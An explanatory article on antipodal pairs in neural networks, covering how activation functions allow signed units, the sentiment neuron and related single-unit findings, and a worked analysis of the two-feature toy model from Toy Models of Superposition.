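# Antipodal pairs in neural networks: two features stored at opposite signs of one unit

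## Neurons, features and the sign of an activation

An antipodal pair is two properties of the input that share a single line inside a neural network, with positive values standing for one property and negative values for the other. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) found such pairs in very small networks trained on artificial data in which any two properties rarely occurred together. The pairs matter for interpretability research, the attempt to work out what the numbers inside a trained network stand for. Researchers often characterise a unit by the inputs that produce its highest values, which leaves its negative values unexamined.

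### The basic terms

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, combines them using weights learned in training, and produces another list. A layer's outputs for a given input are its activations. One can picture them as the coordinates of a point, so a layer with activations 0.2, 0 and 1.5 maps its input to a point in three-dimensional space.

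Many layers also apply an activation function, a fixed function that transforms each number separately. A neuron is one coordinate of such a layer. The broader term "dimension" means any independent direction in the space, whether or not it runs along a coordinate axis. Without an activation function, the coordinate axes have no special status. Elhage and colleagues illustrate this with word embeddings, the vectors that represent words at the input of a language model. If we multiply every embedding by an invertible matrix and undo the multiplication in the next layer's weights, the model computes exactly what it did before, but the embeddings have different coordinates. They therefore use "neuron" only for coordinates of a layer with an activation function.

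A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, with a value that is zero when the property is absent. In a vision model, it might be a curve or a dog's snout. For text, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), gives the examples of being in French and mentioning a dog. Elhage and colleagues consider three working definitions of "feature" and commit to none of them.

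Most work on the subject assumes that features correspond to directions. Each feature has a feature direction, a vector that it adds to the layer's activations, scaled by the feature's value. If French has the direction w₁ and dogs the direction w₂, a text with the feature values f₁ and f₂ produces the activations

h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂,

and further features add further terms. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the example of furriness. A picture of a cat lands far along the furriness direction and also far along the one for pointy ears, and its position along each reflects how salient that property is in the picture.

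Features differ in how often they turn up. Write p for the probability that a feature is nonzero on a given input. If one text in a hundred mentions a dog, then p = 0.01 for that feature, and a feature with a small p is sparse. (Elhage and colleagues use the letter S for the opposite quantity, 1 − p.)

Superposition is the representation of more features than there are dimensions. The simplest case after the antipodal pair is three features in a plane. Their directions cannot all be perpendicular, but they can be unit vectors spaced 120° apart. If the first feature then has value 1 and the others are absent, a readout along either of the other two directions gives −0.5 instead of zero. This false reading is called interference, and it equals the overlap between the two directions (their inner product) times the value of the feature that causes it.

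A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated features. Superposition produces such neurons, but so do feature directions that don't line up with individual neurons, as Shi and colleagues demonstrate with a rotation. Take two neurons and two features, with French on the first axis and dogs on the second, and rotate both directions anticlockwise by 45°. French now has the direction (0.71, 0.71) and dogs the direction (−0.71, 0.71). Both neurons respond to both features, but the directions are still at right angles and the layer has lost no information. The first neuron is positive for French and negative for dogs, so on its own it looks like evidence of an antipodal pair. The second neuron is positive for both, which shows that the features are not antipodal. A claim about an antipodal pair therefore has to rest on the feature directions across the whole layer.

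### Which units can take both signs

Whether a neuron has a usable negative side depends on its activation function. The table gives the outputs of four common functions for inputs of +1, −1 and −3.

| Function | Formula | Input +1 | Input −1 | Input −3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | the larger of x and 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| tanh | (eˣ − e⁻ˣ)/(eˣ + e⁻ˣ) | 0.76 | −0.76 | −0.995 |
| GELU | x·Φ(x) | 0.84 | −0.16 | −0.004 |
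| Swish | x/(1 + e⁻ˣ) | 0.73 | −0.27 | −0.14 |

ReLU passes positive values unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so a ReLU neuron's output is never negative. Tanh treats both signs alike, so a tanh neuron can carry as much in its negative outputs as in its positive ones, up to a limit of 1 in either direction.

*Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) defines the GELU as the input x multiplied by Φ(x), the probability that a standard normal variable is at most x. The paper notes that the output can be negative, unlike a ReLU's, and that it does not always rise with the input. *Complexity Measures for Neural Networks with General Activation Functions Using Path-based Norms* (2020) gives the slope as Φ(x) + xφ(x), where φ is the standard normal density. The slope is zero near x = −0.75, where the output reaches its minimum of about −0.17. Below that point,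 the output rises back towards zero. Inputs of −0.25 and −1.5 both produce an output of about −0.10, so a later layer that receives only this output cannot distinguish them. A GELU neuron can therefore output negative values but cannot use them to carry a second graded quantity, because a feature that pushed the input further below −0.75 would bring the output closer to zero.

Swish has the same dip, with a floor of about −0.28. On its own it would be no better than GELU at holding two signs. Its importance comes from its place in gated units, above all SwiGLU, which Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, proposed because it improved prediction, with no explanation of why it should. A SwiGLU neuron computes two separate weighted sums of its input, x_gate and x_in, and outputs

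Swish(x_gate) · x_in.

The second factor, x_in, does not pass through an activation function. With x_gate = 2, the output is about 5.3 when x_in = 3 and about −5.3 when x_in = −3. When the gate is negative, the signs flip and the outputs are smaller in magnitude. With x_gate = −1, the output is about −0.8 when x_in = 3 and about +0.8 when x_in = −3. Each output sign can therefore come from two combinations of input signs, and those two combinations need not have anything in common.

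Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, infer that one neuron can add its output vector to the network's running state in one context and subtract it in another. In *GLUScope*, which describes a tool for inspecting such neurons, Gerstner and Schütze (2026) recorded activations on about 20 million tokens (words or pieces of words) for the language model OLMo-7B-0424. One neuron in the last layer had a positive gate and a negative second factor, and therefore a negative output, 67.7% of the time. They chose this neuron as a showcase, so the figure does not indicate the average, but looking only at its positive outputs would miss most of what it does. Gated units are common. *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) lists PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen among the model families that adopted SwiGLU, one type of gated unit.

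The residual stream of a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, restricts sign the least. For each token, the transformer keeps a running vector, and each layer reads from that vector and adds its output to it. No activation function acts on the sum, so the value along any direction can be positive or negative and of any size. By the definition above, the residual stream has dimensions but no neurons, and a sign there has meaning only relative to a chosen direction and zero point.

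The sign of an activation depends on where zero is set, which usually gets too little care. *Quasi-Orthogonality and Polysemy* (2025) writes the signed coordinate of an activation vector h along a unit direction u as u·(h − h₀), where h₀ is a baseline that the researcher has to declare. If pictures score between 2 and 6 for furriness and the baseline is the average of 4, roughly half the pictures get negative values. Those pictures show animals somewhat less furry than average, not an opposite of fur or a second feature.

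### One quantity with two ends, or two features back to back

Once a unit really does respond on both sides of zero, the phrase "one neuron, two opposing concepts" can mean either of two things.

A unit that takes both signs may carry a bipolar feature, a single quantity that can be positive or negative. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an axis from "pressure too high" to "pressure too low". The quantity is the deviation from the proper pressure, so a small positive value means the pressure is slightly too high, and zero means it is correct. Sentiment from good to bad has the same form.

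The two signs of an activation can also represent an antipodal pair, which is two features whose directions are exact or near negatives of each other. For example, if one dimension stores French at +1 and dogs at −1, so that h = f₁ − f₂, a French text without dogs gives 1 and an English text about a dog gives −1. A text with neither feature gives 0, but so does a French text about a dog. Shi and colleagues, who work through this case in general form, point out that the natural readout then registers both features as absent. The word "antipodal" describes only the geometry, so French and dogs need not be opposites in meaning.

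A unit that stores two features at opposite signs can look like a unit that stores one signed feature. For example, the network might detect "pressure too high" and "pressure too low" by separate routes and store them as two features, rather than as one feature for pressure. A list of the inputs with the highest and lowest activations would be the same in both cases.

The most direct way to test whether a unit stores two features or one two-directional concept is to use inputs that have both properties. The French text about a dog comes out at zero, which is wrong because both properties are present. A review with equal amounts of praise and complaint will also come out near zero on a sentiment axis, but there zero is a fair summary, so cancellation is evidence of two features only when it loses information. The test is unavailable when the two properties exclude each other, as with a single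 pressure reading, and some experiments rule it out by design. Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025), in *AbsTopK*, show a unit that is positive for "man" and negative for "woman" on pairs of sentences that differ only in that word. They interpret it as a single two-directional concept, which may well be right. But no sentence in the contrast combines the two words, so a pair of separate features would pass the same test.

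When no inputs contain both features, weak activations can help show whether the unit represents one scale or two unrelated features. If the unit represents pressure, slightly positive and slightly negative inputs should both concern pressures close to normal. If it represents French on one side and dogs on the other, weakly activating inputs from the two sides should have no more in common than strongly activating ones. It also matters whether the negative side represents an opposite or just an absence. *The Geometry of Conceptors in Neural-Activation Spaces* (2026) distinguishes three comparisons for depressive symptoms: ordinary functioning, the explicit absence of symptoms, and flourishing. Only flourishing is a plausible opposite end of the same scale.

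The choice of method can also determine whether a concept with two values is learned as one feature or two. *Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection* (2026) describes both options: contrasting the values with each other yields one feature with two poles, while learning each value's presence from its own examples yields two features. The choice had practical effects in the conceptors paper, which fitted an operation to amplify a concept in a model's activations. Fits that contrasted both poles strengthened both, on average, in all 30 conditions (fifteen combinations of model and concept, each under two calibrations). With the same setting, fits of one pole against a neutral reference did so in 7 of 30. This is a good reason to fit both poles if the aim is to steer a model in both directions, but it is weak evidence that the model itself holds one quantity, because the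 two poles came from the data used for the fit.

Interventions test more directly what the network does with a unit, by changing its activation, leaving the rest unchanged, and observing the output. A unit with one output vector can only add or subtract that vector, so its two signs push the next layer's input in opposite directions whatever they represent. A two-way effect therefore doesn't by itself show that the two signs represent opposite concepts. Wieciech and colleagues studied sparse autoencoders, networks that rebuild a layer's activations from a few active units. They found that single signed units could steer the output in both directions, but a blinded audit rarely found that a unit's two sides were nameable opposites.

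The two cases are easier to tell apart when the activation is lowered gradually from +1 to −1. For French and dogs, the effects of French should disappear as the activation falls from 1 to 0, and the effects of dogs should appear only below zero. For a bipolar feature, the same effect should weaken, vanish and then reverse. Gerstner and Schütze (2025) examined a neuron in OLMo-7B that comes close to this second pattern. Under the right gate condition, its negative activations promote the word "when" in proportion to the presence of time-related words, and its positive activations suppress "when" if such words are absent. This test is not conclusive, because a network could apply two thresholds to pressure, one for a high-pressure alarm and one for a low-pressure alarm, and the bipolar feature would then behave much like a pair under intervention.

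## Before 2022: single units with two meaningful ends

Researchers found units whose sign was meaningful several years before anyone had a theory of features sharing a dimension. The work in this section dates mostly from 2015 to 2021 and is mainly of historical interest, because it concerns recurrent networks and image models that newer designs have largely replaced. It shows which kinds of two-sided unit were already known when the toy models of 2022 produced antipodal pairs.

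### The sentiment neuron

Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a recurrent language model with a single layer of 4,096 units to predict the next byte (roughly, the next character) of Amazon product reviews. They trained it on over 82 million reviews, or about 38 billion bytes, without sentiment labels.

The network was a type of LSTM (long short-term memory), which reads a text one step at a time and keeps a memory value, or cell, for each unit. Karpathy, Johnson and Li (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, give the standard rule for updating a cell:

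c_new = f · c_old + i · g.

Here f and i are gates with values between 0 and 1, and g is a new contribution between −1 and 1. If a cell holds 0.8 and the text turns to a complaint, with f = 1, i = 0.5 and g = −1, the cell drops to 0.3. A second complaint of the same strength takes it to −0.2. A cell can keep a running score that crosses zero in either direction. Radford and colleagues used a variant called the multiplicative LSTM, which learned faster in their trials. They applied tanh to the cell values at the end of each text, so every unit gave a number between −1 and 1. Since the gates and the tanh act on each cell separately, these units are neurons in the sense defined earlier.

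To turn the model into a sentiment classifier, the OpenAI team used labelled reviews to fit a logistic regression, which computes a weighted sum of the unit values and converts it into a probability. They added an L1 penalty, which pushes the weights of unhelpful units to zero. The classifier reached 91.8% on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a set of labelled sentences from film reviews, where the previous best was 90.2%. According to OpenAI's post *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), the team noticed that the classifier relied on surprisingly few units and, on investigating, found one that predicted sentiment very well.

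Radford and colleagues then examined this unit alone on full-length film reviews from IMDB. A histogram of its final values had two peaks, one for negative reviews and one for positive. A single threshold on the unit classified 92.30% of the test reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for a classifier that used all 4,096 units.

The gap between the two humps may come from the choice of reviews, since the IMDB collection leaves out those with middling ratings. Within a review, the unit's values look more like a graded score than a switch with two positions. OpenAI's post describes large shifts at words such as "best" and "horrendous", and further updates at the ends of phrases and sentences. Radford and colleagues call the unit an online estimate of the review's local sentiment, meaning it follows the passage the model has just read.

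They also tested whether the unit affects the model's writing by fixing its value at +1 or −1 at every step of text generation. The samples generated at +1 contain a recommendation for trousers and praise for a hammock, while those at −1 contain complaints about wasted money and broken products. Some negative samples also contain praise, and one describes a product as great shortly before describing it as broken. Radford and colleagues suggest that this may reflect the training data, which contained more than five times as many five-star reviews as one-star reviews.

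This is good evidence that the unit influences the sentiment of the output, although it consists of printed samples, not a measured success rate. It is weaker evidence about how the unit represents sentiment. The experiment fixed the unit only at the two extremes, so it cannot show whether the effect weakens towards zero and then reverses, as one would expect of a single quantity. A praise detector and a complaint detector that wrote to the same cell with opposite signs could have produced similar samples. The unit's graded values make a bipolar feature the simpler reading. Even if there were two detectors, they would track opposite judgements of the same product, so they would not be unrelated features sharing a unit.

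Radford and colleagues don't settle why the network put sentiment on one neuron rather than on some other direction in the layer, but they offer two suggestions. Tracking sentiment helps the model predict the text of a review. The gates of an LSTM also act on each cell separately, which may encourage features to line up with individual cells. For example, the network can preserve a score held in one cell by keeping that cell's forget gate, f, close to 1. If the score were spread over many cells, the network would have to coordinate many gates to preserve it.

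### How far the unit stood alone

Using all 4,096 units improved accuracy on IMDB by only 0.58 percentage points over the sentiment neuron alone. Radford and colleagues took this to suggest that the single unit held almost all of the model's information about sentiment. But the gain would also be small if the other units held much the same information.

Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, checked this by removing the unit. They took the weights Radford and colleagues had released and trained new classifiers on four datasets, with the following accuracies in per cent.

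| Dataset | All units | Sentiment neuron removed | Sentiment neuron only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Sentiment Treebank | 91.76 | 91.87 | 88.52 |
| Rotten Tomatoes short reviews | 87.52 | 86.96 | 84.52 |
| Amazon customer reviews | 91.38 | 90.72 | 88.33 |
| IMDB full-length reviews | 92.28 | 91.77 | 91.46 |

Removing the neuron cost at most 0.66 points, and on the Treebank accuracy rose slightly. The neuron alone came within a point of the full set on IMDB but fell about three points short on each of the other datasets, which consist of much shorter texts. The near-equality that Radford and colleagues reported was therefore partly a result of the dataset they used. (The IMDB figures differ a little from theirs because Donnelly and Roegiest made their own division into training and test data.)

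Donnelly and Roegiest also trained 1,000 classifiers on the Treebank, each with 100 randomly chosen units. Most of them did better than the sentiment neuron alone. Since 100 units are only about 2.4% of the layer, a random sample could hardly do this well unless information about sentiment was widely spread. The comparison favours the classifiers, which used 100 units against one, so it doesn't show that the sentiment neuron is ordinary. Donnelly and Roegiest also report that some other units, tested one at a time, rivalled the sentiment neuron.

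The removal affected only the classifier. The language model still had the neuron when it read the reviews, so the experiment does not measure how much the model depends on it to generate text. The steering result still holds, but the neuron's axis is not the model's whole representation of sentiment. Later work on larger models looks instead for a direction, which does not have to align with a single neuron. *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* reports that, across a range of models, a single direction captures most of the feature, with positive sentiment at one extreme and negative at the other.

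When Donnelly and Roegiest trained their own copy of the model, a strongly predictive neuron appeared again, but with the opposite polarity. An earlier reproduction by Nvidia had found the same reversal. Either polarity can arise because negating the input to tanh negates its output. If we negate the weights that produce g for one cell, and also negate all the weights that read from the cell, its value changes sign at every step but the network makes exactly the same predictions. Nothing in training favors either version. The sign matters to anyone who studies only a unit's highest values, because they would find praise in one copy of the model and complaints in the other.

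In their last test, they added "Wonderful" or "Terrible" to the end of every test example and classified it from the final values of all the units. On the Treebank, accuracy fell from 91.76% to 52.17% with "Wonderful" and to 72.16% with "Terrible". One extra word barely affected the much longer IMDB reviews, but ten words reduced accuracy to 50.30% and 53.17% respectively, little better than guessing. A classifier that used each unit's average over the whole text stayed at about 89% on the Treebank with either word.

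This test used the whole layer, so it doesn't isolate the sentiment neuron, but the result fits the description of that neuron as an estimate of local sentiment. The result also makes it harder to use mixed inputs to tell one feature from two. In a recurrent network, the neuron's final value need not be near zero after a review with equal praise and complaint, because it may mostly reflect whichever came last, so a fair test would have to vary their order.

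### Cells that track quotations

Two years before the sentiment neuron was reported, Karpathy and colleagues found simpler units of this kind in smaller LSTMs. They trained character-level models on *War and Peace* and the Linux kernel source code, then coloured passages by the value of a single cell after tanh, from red at −1 to blue at +1. Some cells tracked a recognisable property of the text. One turned on inside quotation marks, and others turned on inside code comments or the parentheses after an "if". Another measured position in a line, starting high and falling with each character until the next line.

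In Karpathy and colleagues' example, the quotation cell held its state for about 230 characters. During training, the error signal reached back only 100 characters, so the model could not have learned directly from a dependency that long. The researchers suggest that the cell first developed on shorter quotations and then generalised. They show these cells in coloured passages, which make the pattern easy to see but don't give an error rate.

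Radford and colleagues describe the sentiment unit as in many ways a scaled-up example of the same phenomenon. The comparison is fair in that these are all single readable units, but the ends of their scales mean different things. Suppose a cell is at +1 inside quotations and −1 outside them. The negative value only records that there is no quotation, so we can set the baseline at −1 and treat the cell as an ordinary feature with the value 2 inside a quotation and 0 outside. This shift would not work for sentiment, because a neutral review lies between two real opposites. The line-position cell carries a graded quantity, and if its value crosses zero on the way down, the crossing only marks a point somewhere along the line.

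### Driving a neuron down as well as up

*Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) examined both the positive and negative sides of neurons in GoogLeNet, an image classifier, using generated pictures that either activate a chosen neuron strongly or drive its activation as low as possible. The procedure starts from random noise, calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the neuron's activation, changes the pixels to raise or lower it, and repeats. The article shows the negative pictures alongside real photographs that produce the lowest activations and others that produce slightly negative ones.

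GoogLeNet uses ReLU, which replaces a neuron's negative values with zero, so later layers never receive them. An image that drives the neuron negative therefore shows what keeps it off and can't show a second signal that it sends to those layers.

A first-layer neuron's negative picture always looks like the opposite of its positive one. The neuron computes a weighted sum w·x of the pixel values x in a small patch, measured from mid-grey. Among patches of the same overall strength, the sum is highest when x points along w and lowest when x points along −w, which is the same pattern with its colours reversed. This is true for any weights, so the reversed pattern is not evidence that the network learned a second feature. The same reasoning doesn't apply to later layers, where *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images* (Hamblin, Saha and colleagues, 2024) found that the lowest-scoring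 images seemed to be paired arbitrarily with the highest-scoring ones.

*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) reports that negative values before the ReLU were often interpretable in CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. One neuron responded most strongly to images connected with mental illness, including written words such as "depression" and "anxiety". Its most negative values came from scenes of exercise, sport and music events. The person who labelled the images could not see their activations, so the pattern is less likely to reflect the labeller's expectations. One could read the neuron as a rough scale of mood, but the ReLU removes the distinction between a sporting event and an image unrelated to mood.

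Olah and colleagues found a GoogLeNet neuron that responded both to the faces of cats and foxes and to the bodies of cars. They took such mixtures of unrelated features as a sign that neurons may be the wrong units for understanding a network. But the animals and the cars both raised the neuron's activation, so they were not an antipodal pair.

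## 2022: why two features can share one dimension

In the smallest model of Elhage and colleagues, the two features can end up on opposite sides of zero, unlike the animals and cars that shared one side of a GoogLeNet neuron. The model has one hidden dimension and four adjustable numbers, so we can work through every kind of input by hand.

### The model

The model compresses a list of feature values into a shorter list and then reconstructs the original from it. Here the features are the two from earlier, French with value x₁ and dogs with value x₂. In the synthetic data, each feature is zero with probability 1 − p and otherwise takes a uniformly random value between 0 and 1. The two features are independent, so both are active on a fraction p² of inputs.

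The hidden layer holds a single number,

h = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂,

or h = Wx with W = [w₁, w₂]. The model then uses the same two weights to read the features back:

x₁′ = ReLU(w₁h + b₁) and x₂′ = ReLU(w₂h + b₂),

or x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b). Using the same weights in both directions leaves no doubt about which hidden direction stands for which feature. The biases b₁ and b₂ are constants that training also adjusts. They allow the model to output a fixed guess for a feature that it doesn't store.

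Training lowers the average of

I₁(x₁ − x₁′)² + I₂(x₂ − x₂′)²,

where I₁ and I₂ are the importances of the features, meaning how heavily an error on each one counts. Both are 1 in what follows until stated otherwise.

The ReLU acts only on the outputs, so h is a dimension rather than a neuron and can be positive or negative. A ReLU on h would set its negative values to zero, so h could no longer hold an antipodal pair.

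### Four settings of the weights

Elhage and colleagues compare three natural ways to store two features in one dimension: W = [1, 0], W = [0, 1] and W = [1, −1]. The table adds a fourth, W = [1, 1], which puts both features on the same side. It gives the outputs (x₁′, x₂′) when each feature is either absent (0) or fully present (1) and both biases are zero.

| W | Neither | French only | Dogs only | Both |
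|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| [1, 0] | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | (1, 0) |
| [0, 1] | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| [1, 1] | (0, 0) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (2, 2) |
| [1, −1] | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 0) |

With W = [1, 0], the model stores the French feature perfectly and the dog feature not at all. W = [0, 1] does the reverse. W = [1, 1] is worse than either, because a French text and a text about a dog produce the same h. Each output depends on the input only through h, so it has the same value for both texts whatever the biases are.

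The antipodal pair has W = [1, −1], so h = x₁ − x₂. The French readout is ReLU(x₁ − x₂), and the dog readout is ReLU(x₂ − x₁). The reconstruction is exact in each of the following three cases. If a text has neither feature, h and both outputs are zero. If French has the value 0.8 and there is no dog, h is 0.8. The French readout gives 0.8, and the dog readout computes −0.8, which the ReLU turns into zero. If dogs have the value 0.5 and the text is not in French, h is −0.5. The dog readout multiplies this by −1 to give 0.5, and the French readout gives zero.

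The fourth input has French at 0.8 and dogs at 0.5. Now h = 0.3, so the model outputs 0.3 for French and 0 for dogs. Both outputs are too low by 0.5. In general, when both features are active, each output is too low by the smaller of the two input values.

### Interference that costs nothing

The interference between the two features depends on the overlap of their directions, w₁w₂, which is +1 for W = [1, 1] and −1 for W = [1, −1]. When French is 0.8 and dog is absent, the dog readout before the ReLU is therefore +0.8 in the first case and −0.8 in the second. The +0.8 looks exactly like a real dog. Feature values in this data are never negative, so the −0.8 must be false, and the ReLU changes it to 0, the correct value.

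Elhage and colleagues make the point by splitting the average loss according to how many features are active. When one feature is active with value 1 and the biases are zero, the loss, added up over the features, is

Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ReLU(wᵢ²))² + Σ_{i≠j} Iⱼ ReLU(wᵢwⱼ)².

The first sum is the loss from failing to reproduce the active feature, and it shrinks as the model represents more features. The second sum is the loss from interference. For a linear model, "Toy Models of Superposition" adapts an earlier result by Saxe and colleagues to get the same two sums without the ReLUs. When all features are equally important, the losses are as follows.

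| W | Loss from missing features | Interference, linear model | Interference, ReLU model |
|---|---|---|---|
| [1, 0] | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| [1, 1] | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| [1, −1] | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The linear model's loss squares the overlap between the two features, so the overlap's sign makes no difference. Sharing the dimension adds 2 to the loss and dropping a feature adds only 1, so sharing is never worthwhile. With the ReLU, sharing at opposite signs adds no loss as long as only one feature is active.

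A negative bias can push weak positive interference below zero, where the ReLU removes it, but it also lowers the true readings. This is useful in larger models where directions overlap slightly. It doesn't help with W = [1, 1], because the false reading is as large as the true one.

Negative interference is harmless only because the features are never negative. Suppose x₂ were sentiment, ranging from −1 for a bad review to +1 for a good one. A non-French review with x₂ = −0.5 would give h = +0.5, and the model would classify it as French. A feature that can be positive or negative needs both sides of the dimension, so it cannot be half of an antipodal pair under this readout.

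The pair fails when both features are active because their contributions to h cancel. If they are equally strong, no decoder can tell such a text from one with neither feature. A single dimension can avoid this failure with a different code. For on/off features, W = [1, 2] would give the four kinds of input distinct values, h = 0, 1, 2 and 3. Reading French from that code would require a function that is 0 at h = 0, 1 at h = 1, 0 at h = 2 and 1 at h = 3, which a weighted input with one ReLU cannot compute. Elhage and colleagues suspect that trained networks tend not to use codes that need such decoders, but they list this as an open question. The antipodal pair is a good solution when the readout is simple and the features are sparse, and the best code could be quite different if either condition changed.

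### The cost with on/off features

The failure matters more when the two features occur together more often. Shi and colleagues work this out for features that are either 0 or 1, each active with probability p. The pair makes an error only when both features are active, which happens with probability p². It then misses both, for a squared error of 2, so its average error is 2p². A model that stores French and always outputs zero for dogs has a squared error of 1 whenever a dog appears, so its average error is p. The pair is better when 2p² is less than p, or when p is below 1/2. Edmonds (2024) gets the same totals from the same matrix in an informal note, *Random Superposition*.

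Out of 400 texts at p = 0.05, an average of 361 have neither feature, 38 have exactly one, and 1 has both. The pair reconstructs 399 texts perfectly and misses both features in the remaining one, for an average error of 2/400 = 0.005. The model that drops dogs gets 20 texts wrong, for an average error of 20/400 = 0.05. Making the features half as common would halve this model's error but divide the pair's by four, which is why sparsity strongly favours the pair.

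The comparison slightly overstates the error of dropping a feature because, as Shi and colleagues point out, the model would do better to output the missing feature's average value than zero. Its error would then be the feature's variance, p(1 − p), and the pair would have the lower error only when p is below 1/3. At p = 0.05, this reduces the error only from 0.05 to 0.0475.

### What a linear readout recovers

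The survey also uses this example to show how much the answer depends on the method of reading. Shi and colleagues score a readout by

R² = 1 − (average squared error) / (variance of the feature),

which is 1 for a perfect readout and 0 for one that does no better than always answering with the average. An on/off feature has the variance p(1 − p), and the ReLU readout of the pair has an average squared error of p² for each feature. So for each feature

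R² = 1 − p²/(p(1 − p)) = 1 − p/(1 − p).

At p = 0.05, this is 1 − 0.0025/0.0475, or about 0.95. At p = 0.01 it is about 0.99.

A linear readout predicts French as a constant plus a multiple of h. The R² of the best such readout equals the squared correlation between x₁ and h. If each feature has variance v, then h = x₁ − x₂ has variance 2v because the features are independent, and the covariance of x₁ with h is v. The squared correlation is therefore v²/(v · 2v) = 1/2. This doesn't depend on the frequency p, so making the features rarer doesn't improve the readout.

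The best linear readout for French is p + h/2. At p = 0.05, it gives 0.55 instead of 1 for a French text without a dog, and −0.45 instead of 0 for an English text about a dog. A steeper line would do better on the French text but worse on the English one, and a flatter line would do the opposite. A ReLU readout avoids this tradeoff because it can equal h when h is positive and stay at zero when h is negative.

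In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) call this non-linear superposition, which means that some decoder recovers the overlapping features to within a chosen tolerance, but no linear decoder does. For example, if we require an R² of at least 0.9, the ReLU readout of the pair meets the requirement whenever p is at most 1/11 (about 0.09), but the best linear readout never does.

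This affects the linear probe, a standard interpretability method that fits a linear function to predict a known property from a layer's activations. A probe for French fitted to h could have an R² of only 0.5 even though the layer holds the language almost perfectly, because a linear function of h cannot remove the effect of dogs. Someone might misread that score as a sign that the layer holds only a rough trace of French. Shi and colleagues conclude that a low score on a linear probe need not mean that the feature is absent.

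The score can be much lower than 1/2 if the features are not equally common. If French occurs in 1% of texts and dogs in 10%, most of the variation in h comes from dogs, and the best linear readout of French has an R² of only about 0.10. The ReLU readout still reaches about 0.90.

The limit applies to linear regression probes scored by squared error, but not in the same way to classifiers. A rule that calls a text French when h is above 0.5 is wrong only when a French text also mentions a dog, which happens in 1 in 400 texts at p = 0.05. A logistic regression, such as the one that led to the sentiment neuron, can learn a rule of this kind. It would be sensible to fit a readout with a threshold or a ReLU to the same activations before taking a weak linear fit as evidence that a feature is missing.

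### Where the pair stops paying

The features in the 2022 model take graded values and can differ in importance. The same argument applies, though the arithmetic changes. Here French has importance 1 and dogs have importance I, which is at most 1, so dogs are the feature to drop if the model can keep only one.

The pair makes an error only when both features are active, and each output is then off by the smaller of the two values. Call it m. For two independent values spread evenly over [0, 1], m is greater than t with probability (1 − t)², so its density is 2(1 − t). The average of m² is therefore

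∫₀¹ t² · 2(1 − t) dt = 2/3 − 1/2 = 1/6.

Both features are active with probability p², and the error counts once for French and I times for dogs. The pair costs

(1 + I)p²/6.

If the model drops dogs, its best constant output is their mean, p/2. The average of x₂² is p/3, so the variance that remains is p/3 − (p/2)², and dropping dogs costs

I(p/3 − p²/4).

*Emergent Phases of Superposition* (Guo, Liu and Gore, 2026) gives a formula for the loss from an unrepresented feature with any distribution of values. For values uniform on [0, 1], the formula reduces to the same expression.

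Setting the two costs equal and dividing by p gives (1 + I)p/6 = I(1/3 − p/4), so the costs cross at

p = 4I/(2 + 5I).

For equally important features, the crossing is at 4/7, or about 0.57. When the dog feature is more important than the French feature, the model should drop the French feature instead, and the same steps give p = 4/(5 + 2I).

| Importance of dogs (French = 1) | The pair is cheaper when p is below |
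|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 0.16 |

Pairing works best when the two features are about equally important. When one matters far more, occasional errors on it outweigh the benefit of storing the other. But even a feature that is a tenth as important is worth pairing if it is active on fewer than about one input in six. At p = 0.05, the loss from pairing is about a nineteenth of the loss from dropping a feature when both are equally important, and a little under a third when one is a tenth as important as the other.

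As p rises through the crossing, the best weight for dogs among the settings compared here jumps from −1 to 0. The lowest achievable loss doesn't jump, because the two losses are equal at the crossing, but its slope changes suddenly. With equal importances, the slope falls from about 0.38 to about 0.05 as p passes 4/7. Physicists call a change with this kind of kink a first-order phase transition.

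Elhage and colleagues looked for this change in trained models. They fixed one feature's importance at 1, varied the other's from 0.1 to 10, and varied p for both from 1 down to 0.01. At each combination they trained ten models, discarded the one with the highest loss and averaged over the rest. They then plotted whether the feature of varying importance was missing, occupied the dimension alone or shared it, and compared this plot with a second diagram calculated from the losses of [1, 0], [0, 1] and [1, −1]. Both diagrams show sharp boundaries between the three outcomes, and the features share the dimension only when they are sparse. They call this a phase change, using the term for any discontinuous change, although the stricter definition in physics requires an infinitely large system.

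The calculated diagram compares only the solutions included in it, so it could miss a better one. In a comment published with the paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind removed the biases and calculated the expected loss exactly for every pair of weights. He found a fourth kind of solution, a scaled-down version of W = [1, 1] in which both weights are close to 1/√2 ≈ 0.71. Each output is then the average of x₁ and x₂, so the outputs don't show which feature is present. McGrath called this the "confused feature" regime and found it where features are dense and both are important.

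In the confused solution, each output is off by half the difference between x₁ and x₂. With equal importances, the total error averages p/3 − p²/4, the same as dropping one feature and outputting its mean. A model without biases cannot output that mean, so dropping a feature gives an average error of p/3 and the confused solution is better. The confused solution is exact when both features are active at equal strength, where the antipodal pair loses both, and wrong when only one is active, where the pair is exact. As p rises, the first situation becomes more common relative to the second.

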